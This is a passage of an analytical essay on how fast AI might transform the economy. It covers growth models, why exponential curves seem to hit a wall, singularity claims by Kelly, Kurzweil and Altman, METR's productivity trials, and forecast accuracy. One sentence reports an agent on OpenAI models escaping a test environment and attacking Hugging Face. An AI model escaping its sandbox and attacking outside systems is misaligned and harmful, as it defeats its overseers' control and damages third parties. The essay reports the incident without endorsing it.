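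In one economic model, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes and income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. Even in this second scenario, growth rises for years before it explodes, because the last tasks that still need people limit output until machines take them over.

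Some historical evidence supports this caution. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's remark that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, though nobody is 100 million times more productive. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and automating one part can make the others more valuable.

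Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calculates that an infinite supply of software would make the United States only 2% richer, because software is about 2% of its output. That figure is right if the elasticity of substitution between software and other goods (σ) is 0.5, but at 0.8 the same formula gives about 8%. The calculation also assumes that software goes on doing only what it does now. People who expect an explosion have in mind abundant software taking over accounting, design and customer service, which would affect a much larger share of the economy.

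*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, on the grounds that AI will automate work earlier than Jones assumes.

The economist John Quiggin points out that when technology makes something cheaper, its importance to the economy depends on how much more of it people buy. If the price of a service falls by 90% and people buy ten times as much, they spend the same as before. If they buy only five times as much, spending halves, and each further improvement adds half as much to total growth. An industry that makes up 4% of the economy and improves by 25% a year adds about one percentage point to growth, but at 2% of the economy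 it adds only half a point. Computing prices seem to have fallen about as fast as use grew, so information technology has stayed at roughly 3% to 4.5% of American output since 1985, by Jones's figures.

### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this pace, they imagine the century since 1925 happening ten times as fast. The first non-stop flight across the Pacific would have taken place in 1925, and people would have walked on the Moon in 1929.

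The argument compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year worldwide. The cost of running an AI model of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models has been growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would allow the number of AI workers to grow 25-fold a year. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI contributes little to it. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, the total starts to grow hundreds of times faster than before.

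If the pace of discovery grows only with the square root of effort, as Cotra assumed for research labour, a tenfold pace needs a hundredfold effort. If AI labour grows 25-fold a year, it would supply that effort about 17 months after matching human researchers. At 12.5-fold growth, it would take about 22 months. The growth rate of AI labour therefore matters much less than weak links in research. If scarce experiments hold the pace below tenfold, no amount of AI labour will get it there. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly accept this, and expect faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

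They expect explosive industrial growth to follow the technological stage. Robots and automated factories would build more robots and factories, in a physical version of the self-improvement loop. If such a system took a year to build a copy of itself, industry could grow about a thousandfold in ten years. But every input would have to keep up, including mines, power stations, land and permits, and any step that still needed people would limit growth.

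If a century's worth of inventions arrived in a decade, the economy might not change as quickly as the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that people and institutions would not speed up with it. They compare this to technology advancing at its usual pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If they are right about how fast inventions would arrive and Kapoor and Narayanan are right about how slowly they spread, the world would have a growing stock of inventions that few people had put to use.

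### Could AI workers speed up adoption itself?

Kapoor and Narayanan rely on historical cases in which people had to learn to use a new tool. A sufficiently able AI worker could instead learn how a company operates, much as a new employee does, and take over a role without anyone redesigning the work around it. It could also do much of the redesign itself, by connecting old computer systems, documenting procedures and training staff. Companies would need fewer specialized products as AI became more general.

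Competition could also speed up adoption. New plants made the best use of electricity in the 1920s, and a new company could similarly start with AI workers and take customers from slower rivals. In a debate with Kapoor in May 2025, the forecaster Eli Lifland represented *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote in which AI advances very rapidly. Kalish writes in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that in this scenario, the United States and China set up special economic zones with fewer rules, and the pursuit of profit and the rivalry between the two countries weaken other barriers.

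AI could ease some of the four speed limits more than others. Learning curves and product development depend largely on skill and labour, which capable AI could supply. But much of what a company knows is unwritten, so an AI worker would have to learn it on the job, perhaps separately at each company, because firms are reluctant to share sensitive data. Other barriers have little to do with ability. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the cost of not replacing it is enormous. A more intelligent system would not by itself settle who has the authority to approve a change or who is liable if it fails. Hospitals, courts and government offices also have few competitors to force them to hurry. AI workers would therefore probably widen the gap between lightly regulated industries and the rest.

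### What adoption figures can show

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, which is too short for most people to change how they work, so the figure doesn't show how fast the slower stages of adoption go. Many people take it as proof that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a much-discussed app attracts curious people quickly, and that the number of users had apparently only doubled a year later.

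The share of working hours better shows how heavily people use generative AI. Within two years of the first mass-market product, people were using it in 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. This isn't directly comparable with the figure for electricity, which supplied less than 5% of factory power after sixteen or seventeen years. That figure measures how much of the work electricity did, while an hour can count towards AI's share even if AI did little of the work in it. Personal computers are a closer comparison. They reached 20% of American adults in three years, and generative AI reached twice that share in two, but computers cost far more, and their owners may have used them for more hours.

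What people use AI for also matters. In a survey by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors said they used it, but this included having it transcribe dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. A single figure for "doctors using AI" would therefore greatly overstate how much AI had changed medical judgement.

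By Todd's figures, the leading AI companies' combined sales, excluding Google's Gemini, rose 4.7-fold in 2025. This growth is the best evidence that customers find AI worth spending more on. It also bears on Quiggin's point, because sales rose while the price of a given level of ability fell, so growth in demand more than offset the lower prices. But revenue is a poor guide to how widely AI has spread across the economy, since a small number of heavy users could account for much of it.

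Economic indicators should change as the economy adapts to AI, but in spring 2026 they still looked ordinary. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan cited the writer Derek Thompson's observations that American growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. If AI follows the pattern of electrification, the economy would look like this after firms had bought the technology but before they had reorganised. It would also look like this if AI were never going to matter much, so these indicators cannot distinguish between the two possibilities. They can also miss early effects. A company can leave a post unfilled without reorganising anything, and work can speed up without adding to output if both sides do more work against each other, as Kapoor and Narayanan suggest happens in law.

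AI researchers have expected a long delay between ability and use. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The wording of such questions can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, far less than the 69-year gap. Neither date is a firm guide, though, because both were much earlier than in the previous survey, the second by 48 years.

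Only the economic growth figures bear directly on Christiano's test of a slow takeoff. The others measure earlier stages, so they can rise while growth stays the same. Narayanan similarly argued that delegating more research to AI need not speed up the research. In a surge like that of the 1920s, productivity growth would rise in most industries at about the same time, including those far from computing, and that pattern does not appear in these figures.

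## Why does steady exponential growth look like a wall ahead?

Economic growth stayed ordinary in 2026, but the people who run AI companies were announcing a historic break. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) collected their remarks in August. Elon Musk said "We are in the Singularity", and Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, placed humanity in its "foothills". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers "the AI exponential". That term implies something different, because an exponential curve has no break, although one appears to lie slightly ahead of wherever the observer stands.

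### The bend moves with the observer

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. After three years it is 8, and the fourth year adds another 8. After ten years it is 1,024, and the eleventh year adds another 1,024. The coming year always adds as much as all of history so far, so the past looks negligible at every date.

Suppose someone plots the last ten years of a quantity that doubles every year on a square chart, with the latest value at the top. The curve is at about 3% of the chart's height five years before the end and at half the height one year before the end. It stays near the bottom for years and then rises steeply, reaching an angle of 82 degrees at the right-hand edge. If they draw a new ten-year chart five years later, the point that used to be at the edge is in the middle, where the curve's angle is only 12 degrees. At the new right-hand edge, the angle is again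 82 degrees.

This happens because, for exponential growth and no other kind, waiting has the same effect as changing the units. If a quantity doubles every year, it grows 32-fold in five years, and plotting it on a scale 32 times as large makes the curve look exactly the same as before.

The curve's angle at the right edge of the chart depends on how many doublings the chart shows, so a steep edge is not evidence of rapid growth. An economy growing at 3% a year also reaches 82 degrees if the chart covers ten doublings, or about 235 years. With twenty doublings, the angle is 86 degrees.

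### A wall with a date

A hyperbola also rises to a wall, but its wall has a fixed date. The table compares an exponential with a hyperbola whose asymptote is in year 10. Both start at 1 and reach 10 after nine years.

| | Year 0 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 8 | Year 9 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 10 | 12.9 |
| Its growth over the past year | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% |
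| Hyperbola | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 5 | 10 | asymptote |
| Its growth over the past year | 10% | 14% | 20% | 50% | 100% | none |

A rising percentage growth rate distinguishes the hyperbola from the exponential. On a logarithmic axis, the exponential is a straight line and the hyperbola bends upwards. In this simple hyperbola, growth over the past year equals one divided by the number of years left before the asymptote, so 20% growth means five years remain and 50% means two. Observers at different dates on the hyperbola would therefore all calculate the same year for the asymptote, whereas observers on an exponential each see a wall just ahead of themselves.

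The test is hard to apply early on because the hyperbola's growth rate rises only from 10% to 14% in the first three years, which noisy data could easily hide. Growth at a rate of A log A also passes the test, even though it has no asymptote. A single rise in the growth rate, like the one in AI progress in 2024, is not enough to indicate a hyperbola, because a hyperbola's growth rate keeps rising.

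### "Always near"

About twenty years ago, Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, wrote an essay centred on this moving bend. *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium, calls the singularity a "phantom that will materialize anytime you observe exponential acceleration retrospectively". Kelly writes that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the graph in 1800, he would have concluded that the singularity was happening then. (Franklin died in 1790, but the argument applies to any observer in 1800.) Kelly also reproduces a series of charts by Philip Winston. In the first, the curve seems to become vertical in thirty years. Each later chart extends the same curve by ten years, and the part that looked vertical before now looks flatter, while a new stretch beyond it looks vertical.

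Kelly also argues that people can't perceive such a transition while they are inside it. In a story he tells about cavemen around a fire, one suddenly realises that they are talking, and the others want to know whether he has finished with his bone. Kelly used the example of language again in a conversation with the historian Nils Gilman in September 2026. Gilman (2026) reports in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* that Kelly thinks a singularity is visible only in retrospect, so the AI singularity will always seem to be "about to happen". Kelly also finds it silly that people expect AI to bring either heaven on earth or extinction, with nothing in between.

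These two arguments do not fit together well. The first implies that no date on the curve is special, but in the second, something important happens without anyone noticing at the time. If language was a real transition, it was near for the generation that lived just before it. People also sometimes notice a break as it happens, as people did when they heard about the atomic bomb in August 1945.

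Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, accepts most of the first argument, including that exponential growth is smooth, that it looks the same everywhere on the curve, and that the singularity is not a discrete event. But he argues that the growth affects the world more at some points than at others. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million to 80 million, also in three years. Both periods look the same on a logarithmic chart, but the second changed how people lived.

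The best answer to Kelly is that a curve may have no natural scale, but the world has many fixed quantities for it to cross, such as the number of people alive or the ability of a human expert. Kurzweil's forecasts depend on a quantity of this kind. He estimates that simulating all the regions of a human brain would take up to 10^16 calculations a second, which doesn't depend on who draws the chart or when. His dates have stayed the same too. In 2005 he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and machines around 2045, and both dates are now about twenty years closer. The brain estimate could easily be wrong, or might not be what matters, but the moving bend would not be the cause of that mistake.

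Kelly's argument also assumes steady growth, but Kurzweil (2001) had claimed that there is "exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth". Suppose a quantity starts growing at 10% a year, compounded continuously, and the rate doubles smoothly every decade. The quantity then grows about 4-fold in the first decade, 18-fold in the second and 320-fold in the third. There is still no asymptote, but a chart of the third decade would look much steeper than one of the first, and an observer would be right to expect something new.

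### Vertical ahead, flat behind

In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman used the shape of an exponential curve to reassure readers. He wrote that technological progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but is one smooth curve. He asked readers to compare how "something close to AGI by 2025" would have sounded in 2020 with what the five years had been like. Fortune (2025) placed him in the slow, or at least "slowish", takeoff camp, and noted that some people accused him of hype.

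Altman described a second effect, in which "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the least that anyone expects. People are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph and soon start wondering when it will write a beautiful novel. Because this effect comes from people getting used to each advance, it would make the past look dull even if progress were linear.

Altman's essay also contains a reason to doubt the reassurance. He called AI's help with AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said that progress would obviously be different if people could do a decade's worth of research in a year or a month. That would greatly raise the growth rate. Past experience of steady exponential growth is a reasonable guide to what comes next because the growth rate stays the same, but if research became ten times faster, the last five years would be a poor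 guide to the next five.

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz objects that a calm approach to superintelligence is no evidence that its arrival will be calm. He argues that building superintelligence would make the world look strange, but being close to building it does not. He therefore thinks the lack of violent change so far doesn't answer people who expect a violent singularity. Altman wrote that people can adapt to almost anything, and Mowshowitz replies that some changes are more like decapitation. Altman also wrote that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, which Mowshowitz considers a small promise because people did both in 1000 BC.

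Chess, one of Mowshowitz's examples, shows that smooth progress can still have drastic results. Programs improved steadily for decades, without a big jump, and still overtook human players. For a while, a person and a program together could beat a program alone, but eventually the person added nothing. A graph of the programs' ratings doesn't mark the level at which human help stopped being useful. People still play chess and enjoy it, so the example doesn't show that the outcome must be terrible.

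Altman's later statements make it harder to tell where on the curve he thinks the world is. In June 2025 he wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him from July 2026 as saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity". *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he said on a podcast released on 6 December that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Within eighteen months, Altman described the same event as under way and then as still to come. This illustrates Kelly's point well, though Altman may simply use the word loosely.

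His December remarks also qualified the idea of a gentle singularity. Altman said he was not very confident that people could start full recursive self-improvement without something going wrong for them. He called for limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". In 2025 he had expected people to adapt as the changes came, but by the end of 2026 he wanted to control how fast and how far the changes could go, which is much closer to Mowshowitz's position on this point.

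Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that in the gradual version, people could treat each new ability as another sign that the singularity has arrived. That makes the claim almost impossible to test. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group proposed a stricter standard, requiring an AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. In July, an agent running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Jackson said that, by his standard, this did not mean the singularity had begun. The agent was still pursuing a task people had given it, and OpenAI could still shut it down.

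Insiders may have better reasons for sensing a wall than the shape of the curve. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an International Monetary Fund audience in October 2026 to expect rapid change, and he writes in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) that it is evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". In May, he had described in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) the "vertigo" he feels when he looks at the graph of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The frontier on that graph is close to a straight line on either side of its bend in 2024, so the feeling cannot come from a curve shooting up at the edge. Clark attributes it to knowing something about what lies behind the points. Outsiders cannot easily check such knowledge, and he works for a company that benefits if people believe him.

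### Milestones that crowd the present

The choice of data can also create a wall. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plotted major events in the history of life and technology, up to the computer. One axis showed how long ago each event happened, and the other showed the time until the next event. Both axes were logarithmic. The events fell close to a straight line, and the gaps between them got shorter towards the present.

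The blogger Kevin Drum noticed that the line stopped about thirty years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended it to the month before the article and found that inventions as important as agriculture or the computer should have been arriving about a week apart by then.

This absurd result comes from measuring time backwards from the present on a logarithmic axis. Drum's figures roughly fit a rule that the gap between inventions is a quarter of the time since they happened. By this rule, the gap was about 2,500 years ten thousand years ago, 25 years a century ago, and one week a month ago. Infinitely many inventions must then fit in before the day someone draws the chart, so the asymptote falls on that day, whenever it is.

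Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He said that one may extend a straight line only if the time axis is linear, and even then only after checking that the technology can sustain the trend. He meant the milestone chart to show that change had accelerated. He is right that the line can't be extended, but that also means the chart can't help to date a singularity.

Even the acceleration could come from how people choose milestones. Suppose that one important event happened every year for the last 10,000 years. A historian who remembers recent events better might list ten events from the last ten years, ten from the rest of the last century, ten from the rest of the last thousand years and ten from the 9,000 years before that. The average gaps would be about 1 year, 9 years, 90 years and 900 years. On Kurzweil's axes, these gaps would lie on an almost straight line towards the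 present.

In the same book, Kurzweil also plotted fifteen lists of milestones from different sources, so he probably didn't pick events to suit the line. The lists still share a bias toward recent events, because they were all compiled in modern times. Improvements to medieval armour or the rigging of sailing ships mattered enormously to their users, but few modern lists would mention them. For the same reason, the fact that people noticed the pattern independently is only weak support for it. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) recalls that he once thought he was the first to discover the subject, and that he later kept his distance from its growing following because they sounded unscientific to him.

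Technical change may still have accelerated. Economic output has grown much faster in recent centuries than in the distant past, the price of computing has fallen much faster, and neither measure depends on anyone's choice of great inventions. A fair test of the milestone pattern would use lists compiled in, say, 1800 and 1900. If the milestones in each list crowded towards the date it was compiled, the crowding would come mostly from memory. If the gaps in the older lists stopped shrinking well before that date, the acceleration would probably be real.

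### A singularity on a Tuesday

In February 2026 the programmer Cam Pedersen fitted hyperbolas to five measures connected with AI and produced a date for the singularity in 2034, with a countdown in milliseconds. The essay, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, is a joke, but its method is careful enough to be instructive.

Pedersen's measures were scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the amount of AI text a dollar buys, the time between major model releases, the share of code written by the AI assistant Copilot, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour. Each got its own hyperbola of the form

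y = k / (T − t) + c

where *t* is the date and *T* is the date of the asymptote. At first Pedersen looked for the single date that fitted all five best, and the answer was always the latest date the search allowed. The reason is that a hyperbola with a very distant asymptote is almost a straight line, and straight lines fit noisy data well. A less careful analyst could have mistaken the edge of the search for a discovery.

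Pedersen looked for measures that fitted one particular date better than both earlier and later ones, and only the count of papers did. After a reader found three wrong MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them, but the date did not change because MMLU had never affected it. Pedersen concluded that people's excitement about machines is accelerating even though the machines are improving at a constant rate.

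The second half of that conclusion has some support, but the first half does not follow. MMLU scores can't go above 100%, so they could not grow to infinity however able the models became. Pedersen also took the logarithm of text per dollar before fitting the curve, and a straight line through logarithms is exponential growth. The Copilot series had only two points, and a hyperbola of this form can fit two points exactly. That leaves release dates, which are a poor measure of how able the models are. Papers that mention emergence may also have multiplied partly because the word became fashionable.

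Pedersen argues that the social upheaval has already started, because companies are cutting jobs based on what AI might do. According to the figures quoted, US employers announced 1.1 million layoffs in 2025 and explicitly cited AI for just over 55,000 of them, or about 5%. The figures don't show whether expectations about AI caused most of the rest.

### Has it already happened?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) that the singularity has already happened. He identifies it with the Industrial Revolution and says it was over by the end of 1918. He finds every feature that people expect of a singularity in the long nineteenth century. Technology grew exponentially, and even geniuses could not make reliable long-range forecasts. Old limits of space and time disappeared, and people's lives and minds changed profoundly. Markets and bureaucracies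 were vast, inhuman systems for processing information, which kept expanding and treated the people inside them as expendable.

Shalizi calls this a "semi-crank pet notion", and it leaves out the smarter-than-human mind that Good and Vinge considered essential. But unlike the walls on Kelly's exponential, this break involves a rise in the growth rate itself. Hanson estimates that growth became far faster when industry replaced farming. That bend appears on a logarithmic chart whatever year the chart ends.

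To explain why people still place the singularity in the future, Shalizi borrows Hegel's image of the owl of Minerva, which flies only at dusk, meaning that people understand an age only as it ends. People in the nineteenth century noticed the machines, and Thomas Carlyle was already calling his time the "Age of Machinery" in 1829, but the machines' overall effect was much harder to see. At the pace of 1750, world output would have grown by only about half in a sixty-year life. The phrase "industrial revolution" became common in English only after Arnold Toynbee's lectures were published in 1884, about a century after the event began.

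The 1918 date is harder to defend. Someone who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s would have seen the car and the aeroplane arrive before it, but antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer after it. The surge that electricity brought to American factories also came later.

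## How well do people judge the pace of AI progress?

People can misjudge where they are on a steep curve. They also tend to underestimate how fast a compounding quantity will grow, an error called exponential-growth bias that psychologists were measuring long before it mattered for AI.

In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the first few values of a growing series and asked them to predict a later one by intuition. In one series, a pollution index went from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so five years later the index would be about 22,000. Someone who kept adding the latest yearly increase would get only about 610. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct one. The error was larger for faster growth, and it appeared with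 both graphs and numbers. Neither explaining exponential growth beforehand nor everyday experience with growth improved the predictions.

The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman looked for the same error outside the laboratory in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009). They used surveys in which American households guessed the total cost of repaying $1,000 in twelve monthly instalments, and then the interest rate this implied. Someone who guessed $1,200 might answer 20%, but the true annual rate is about 35%, because the debt shrinks with each payment. Most people underestimated the rate. Those who made larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman allowed for many other differences between households. The loan question is an imperfect measure of the bias, though, because forgetting that a debt shrinks is a different mistake from ignoring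 compounding.

Research from the COVID-19 pandemic was more encouraging about training. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found that Americans gave higher estimates of the virus's growth after instructions to avoid the bias. Schonger and Sele (2020) found that people made smaller errors when they saw growth as a doubling time instead of a percentage rate. Logarithmic charts can be harder to read for people who are not used to them. When Romano and colleagues (2020) asked a basic question about a chart of deaths, 84% of people answered correctly from an ordinary chart and only 41% from a logarithmic one.

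None of these experiments involved AI. They are most relevant to measures that compound, such as company revenue or the length of tasks AI can complete. The ECI has risen in nearly straight lines, so someone who extends it by eye should not make this particular mistake.

### Nineteen per cent slower, and feeling faster

People can misjudge speed even in their own daily work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 programmers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7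 Sonnet. Because the programmers defined each task before this decision, AI could not improve the result by producing more lines of code or splitting one job into several.

| Estimate | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, before the results | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, before the results | 38% less |
| The programmers, before starting | 24% less |
| The programmers, after finishing | 20% less |
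| Measured | 19% more |

At these rates, a task that took an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but the programmers believed it took about 48. The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the slowdown could be small. Even 2% more time is far from the roughly 20% less that the programmers believed.

They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, though they misjudged how AI would affect the time needed. Their predictions for each task correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it.

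Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found support for five: the programmers' excessive optimism about AI, their deep knowledge of their projects, the size of those projects, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of unwritten knowledge about the projects.

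These causes mostly explain why the work was slow, but not why the programmers failed to notice. AI may have made the work less tiring, and they may have mistaken ease for speed. Some said the work took less effort, but it was unclear whether they were accepting slower work because it was easier, and the trial did not test whether ease caused the misjudgement. The finding is about experts working on large, mature projects, and a programmer starting a small new project might have saved a great deal of time with the same tools.

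### The trial that programmers avoided

By the time METR (2026) reported on a follow-up trial, AI tools had improved and the experiment had become much harder to run. The follow-up started in August 2025 and covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks in 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 newcomers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include zero.

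METR thinks AI was probably speeding these programmers up by early 2026, and by more than the raw figures show. Many people who expected a lot from AI refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some participants now used several AI agents at once, so they could no longer say how long any one task had taken.

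The programmers' expectations had some predictive value. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's reanalysis of the data, estimates a speed-up of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This suggests that the tasks programmers held back from the experiment would have raised the average.

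A newer design avoids the problem by letting everyone use AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training an AI model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task whose result a computer can measure exactly, so research as a whole may have gained much less. But Anthropic released the two models only about four months apart, and the comparison does not rely on participants' impressions of their own speed.

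### What surveys of staff can tell

Survey estimates of how much AI helps people depend heavily on the question. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. The estimates differ partly because AI changes what people choose to do. With AI, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive chart that would once have taken days, even though the chart isn't worth days of work.

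Even the lower figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. It could see the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew the results of the first trial. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also contain unusually keen users.

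Unreliable survey answers can also be used to support reassuring conclusions. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to show that the model could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. METR replied that the survey results "provide little evidence", because the sample was small, because of how the questions were framed, and because such questions are known to be hard to answer accurately. It agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model.

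### Twelve times the labour, twice the progress

Staff at Anthropic have informally reported that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, according to Cotra, while METR judged that the company's pace of progress had only about doubled. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the first measures staff productivity and the second measures overall progress. In the labour calculation described earlier, the labour required at first rises with the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so doubling the overall pace takes four to nine times the labour. Once the easier ideas have run out, it takes about ten times.

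Before AI helped much with research, a laboratory could keep a steady pace because its staff and computing power grew about fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding improvements. When algorithms improve faster, that difficulty rises faster too, but hiring does not speed up. AI must therefore add more and more labour to hold the new pace.

The amount of extra labour needed depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how long the faster pace has lasted. Suppose algorithms used to double in efficiency once a year and now double 2.5 times a year. The table shows how many times as much labour this takes as before, under Cotra's assumptions.

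| Extra difficulty after each doubling | At the start | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3 | 6.7 | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 50% | 6.3 | 8.5 | 11 | 21 |
| 100% | 6.3 | 11 | 18 | 50 |

The bottom row roughly corresponds to returns to software research (r) of 1, near the middle of the published estimates. In that row, Cotra's tenfold guess fits an acceleration that AI has been driving for about three months. If AI had been driving it for a full year, researchers would need to be about 50 times as productive, far more than even Anthropic's staff have reported. Either ideas are not getting harder to find that quickly, or AI became the main cause of the acceleration only recently. METR's view that other factors played a large part in late 2025 fits the second possibility.

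Cotra remarks that the calculated ten and the reported twelve line up surprisingly well, but also says that substantially more or less than ten is plausible. The agreement is also weak confirmation because the reported figure could be considerably exaggerated and still fit the calculation. In the 2025 trial, the programmers felt about 1.25 times as fast but were actually about 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, and dividing 12 by 1.5 gives 8. In METR's survey, the gain in speed was 1.5 to 2.1 times the gain in value, and dividing 12 by those ratios gives about 6 to 8. Nobody knows whether these corrections apply to Anthropic's researchers, but all the corrected figures lie between four and nine, the range that Cotra calculated before allowing for harder ideas.

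### Who expected too little?

Forecasts are easier to check than impressions because they are written down in advance. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' predictions with what happened over the following 18 months. The general public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months generally took between six and 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, also did comparatively well, with events moving at 70% to 90% of the speed it described.

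Many of the forecasts come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the questions from late 2025, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers those from spring 2026. Epoch AI analysed predictions that 421 people made for 2025. Most of these people had found the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI. Half of the 421 expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

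| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems solved (LiveCodeBench Pro) | Experts: 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest tasks AI completes 80% of the time | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Very hard mathematics problems solved (FrontierMath) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
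| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Yearly sales rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly sales rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Epoch AI's group: $16 billion at the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| Small software repairs completed (SWE-bench Verified) | Epoch AI's group: 88% at the end of 2025 | 81% |
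| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | Epoch AI's group: 2% in 2025 | About 0.6% |

The forecasts for mathematics were the furthest off. The median answer in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was 2054. Todd thought he was expecting fast progress, but he had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

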